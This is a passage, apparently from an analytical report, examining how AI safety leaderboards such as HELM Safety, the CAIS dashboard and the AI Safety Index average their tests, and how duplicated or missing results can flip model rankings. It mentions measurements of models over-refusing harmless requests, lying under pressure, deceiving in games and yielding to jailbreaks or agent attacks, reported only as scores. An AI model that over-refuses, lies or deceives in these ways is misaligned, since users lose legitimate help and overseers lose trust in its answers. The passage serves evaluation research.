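|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | .978 | .972 | .964 | .968 |
| GPT-5.5 | .974 | .972 | .969 | .963 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .962 | .967 | .973 | .963 |
| Grok 4.3 | .874 | .833 | .783 | .839 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .873 | .873 | .873 | .832 |
| GLM 5.1 | .812 | .843 | .883 | .776 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .806 | .753 | .688 | .757 |
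| Mistral Large | .672 | .583 | .473 | .613 |

Adding one copy of BBQ ties GPT-5.5 with Qwen3.6 Max, and adding three puts Claude Opus 4.7 first. These counts are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals. The top scores are also very close. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so one prompt changes a model's mean score by .002, and Qwen's lead over GPT-5.5 equals the effect of two prompts.

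Merging the three tests of harmful requests, the most obvious overlap in the suite, hardly changes the ranking. Claude moves up to tie with GPT-5.5, and every other model keeps its place. The merged tests count for less, but the two leaders do so well on all three that this lowers their scores only slightly relative to their rivals' scores.

HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests may overlap more on HELM Safety than their designs suggest. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work. But according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM Safety sends each harmful request directly, whereas the original test wraps requests in 16 attack methods. Without the attacks, HarmBench is closer to SimpleSafetyTests, and the two have a rank correlation of .83 across the eight models. When Kaiyom and colleagues did add jailbreak text to the requests for nine models, scores fell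 by an average of 25.9%.

All four tests other than BBQ also share a scorer, which averages ratings from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Any bias common to both judges would affect 80% of a model's score.

Each BBQ question has three possible answers, so guessing should give about .33, but Mistral Large scored only .14. HELM Safety requires an exact match with the correct answer, so the model may have lost points for the format of its answers rather than for bias. If so, adding copies of BBQ would give more weight to a formatting error.

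The test with the most influence on the ranking can change even when the tests' weights stay the same. In the scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected in November 2025, all six models scored at least .93 on BBQ, while HarmBench scores ranged from .40 to .98. No other test had a range above .08. Ranking the models by HarmBench alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their mean score, with only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick trading places. By May 2026, BBQ had the widest range.

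### Missing results can matter more than copies

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of .00 on BBQ probably comes from a failed run. Its published average of .87 matches the mean of its other four scores, so HELM Safety appears to have left BBQ out of the average. If the zero counted, Gemini would average .698 and drop from fifth place to seventh.

Leaving missing results out of the mean also lets a model rise in rank when a leaderboard adds copies of a hard test for which the model has no usable result. Gemini has no usable BBQ result, so one added copy of BBQ lowers Grok 4.3's mean without changing Gemini's, which moves Gemini up to fourth place.

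The same thing can happen on the CAIS dashboard. These are its May 2026 results for five of the eight models in the index, where lower is safer:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 | Qwen3.6 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 75.8 | – |
| Virology refusal | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Overconfidence | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
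| MASK | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| Machiavelli | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| TextQuests Harm | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 54.5 | 56.3 |

Agent Red Teaming measures how often attacks on an agent succeed. Qwen3.6 Max has no result for it, so its average covers only the other five tests. That average puts Qwen just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averages 57.7. Qwen would fall behind Gemini if it scored above 64.5 on the missing test, as five of the seven models that took it did. Adding a copy of Agent Red Teaming would move Qwen ahead of GLM 5.1, because GLM's average would rise to 57.6 while Qwen's would stay the same.

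### One test behind a large lead on the CAIS dashboard

Claude Opus 4.7 leads the dashboard by 7.5 points, so changing the winner takes many copies of a test. By the formula for the mean, it would take seven added copies of MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, to put GPT-5.5 first. It would take five added copies of TextQuests Harm, which measures harmful actions in text adventure games, to put Grok 4.3 first.

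But most of Claude's lead comes from the virology test, which measures how often a model refuses dangerous questions about viruses. Across the six tests, GPT-5.5's scores add up to 44.9 points more than Claude's, and virology accounts for 41.7 of them. If CAIS dropped that test, Claude would still be first, but with a score of 33.3 to GPT-5.5's 33.9. Adding one copy of MASK would then put GPT-5.5 ahead. Dropping the virology test and adding copies are both hypothetical changes to CAIS's published results.

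The large gap on virology could justify Claude's lead. The test covers a severe risk that no other test in the suite measures, and nothing suggests that it is a duplicate, so dropping it would remove information.

The dashboard's most likely duplicates are Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, because both observe models playing text-based games. Machiavelli measures deception, however, and the tests' results aren't near-duplicates, since they rank the eight models quite differently (rank correlation −.24). Averaging the two into one column would not change the overall order of the eight models.

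### Four benchmark suites in one safety index

The AI Safety Index counts several benchmarks of the same kind as separate indicators. Four of the nine indicators in its Current Harms domain are HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the CAIS tests. The first three all test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the first two come from Stanford.

The two Stanford benchmarks share a source but aren't near-duplicates. Their rank correlation across the eight models was .47, the lowest of any pair among the four suites. The highest was .76, between AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. Mistral Large came last in all four suites, which raises every correlation.

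Much of the disagreement between the Stanford benchmarks comes from GLM 5.1, which ranks first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety. AIR-Bench has no harmless requests, so a model can't lose points by refusing too much. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which penalises refusing harmless requests, and GLM scored only 0.46 on it.

An extra benchmark has no fixed effect on a company's grade, because the reviewers set their own weights. The grades for Current Harms reflect more than the benchmarks. Grok 4.3 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the CAIS tests and about equally well on both Stanford benchmarks, but xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. That domain also covers privacy, watermarking, safety incidents, military use and protection against harmful fine-tuning.

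Expert reviewers can correct for overlap if they notice that two indicators measure the same thing. They can also make the problem worse, because the splitting bias may lead them to give benchmarks more weight when there are four benchmark indicators than when there is one combined indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

The domains do have fixed weights. Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety has four, but each makes up a sixth of the overall score. Adding indicators to a domain therefore can't increase its weight, but repeating the whole domain would increase it. Z.ai scores .88 overall and Alibaba Cloud scores .87, but Alibaba Cloud has a D− on governance and Z.ai has an F, so counting governance twice would probably reverse their order.

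### Why maintainers prefer simple averages

Even if its tests overlap, a fixed suite with a simple rule solves the serious problem of selective reporting. Before HELM Safety, developers mostly reported results on narrow sets of tests they had chosen themselves. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety runs the same five tests on every model, so developers can't leave out the ones where their models do badly.

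Simple averages are also easy to check. A reader can confirm GPT-5.5's overall score of 76 in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* by averaging 59, 100 and 68. With the same kind of check, a reader can find the missing BBQ result and an error in the AIR-Bench figures that the AI Safety Index reproduces. Those figures give Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of .77, which no weighting could produce from its four domain scores, all between .81 and .85. Such mistakes would be much harder to spot in a ranking that used Nash averaging or sampled similarity weights.

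Stanford CRFM publishes every request and response behind its leaderboards so that others can reproduce the results. Its *HELM Arabic* (2025) includes a June 2026 correction for a bug that left out the background text for some questions in two of the seven tests, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. A plain average counts those two tests as separate evidence, even though they shared this error.

Open code also lets people find accidental double counting. In April 2024, HELM developer Yifan Mai reported on GitHub that HELM's program for summarising results gave extra weight to test runs in more than one group. A leaderboard can therefore count a test twice without anyone adding a copy.

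A third reason is stability over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely the same between editions so that readers can follow each company's progress. Only two of the 37 indicators were new in July 2026. If the test suite is fixed, adding new models also leaves existing scores unchanged under a plain mean, but can change them under Nash averaging.

These are strong reasons to keep the average, but they don't require giving each column equal weight. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which measures capability, uses a simple alternative. Hugging Face's *How the scores are calculated* explains that the leaderboard first averages the parts of a benchmark into one score. For example, one model scored .528, .301 and .220 on the three parts of the reasoning test MuSR, so its MuSR score was .350. If the parts were separate columns, MuSR would have three-eighths of the total weight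 instead of a sixth. Averaging within each benchmark is as easy to check as a plain mean, but it doesn't correct for near-duplicates from different benchmarks.

Safety leaderboards could do the same for groups of tests and publish the result beside the plain mean. On HELM Safety, this would have shown readers that merging the three tests of harmful requests makes little difference, but that changing the weight of BBQ can change which model ranks first.

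### Exposed to rigging, but no sign of it

Adding enough copies of the right test would change all four benchmark rankings, but this is a property of averages, not evidence of misconduct. Stanford and CAIS don't sell any of the models they rank. Kaiyom and colleagues published their reasons for choosing each test, and HELM's leaderboards are now frozen, so no one can skew them by adding tests.

A developer can choose which leaderboard to cite much more easily than it can change one. In May 2026, Qwen3.6 Max led HELM Safety, GLM 5.1 led AIR-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 led TrustLLM and the CAIS dashboard. Each of their developers could truthfully advertise the safest model in the index on a respected benchmark. Claude's lead on TrustLLM depends on one dimension, machine ethics, where it scored .89 and no other model scored above .79. Without that dimension, Qwen would be tied with Claude or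 slightly ahead, at .576 to .574.
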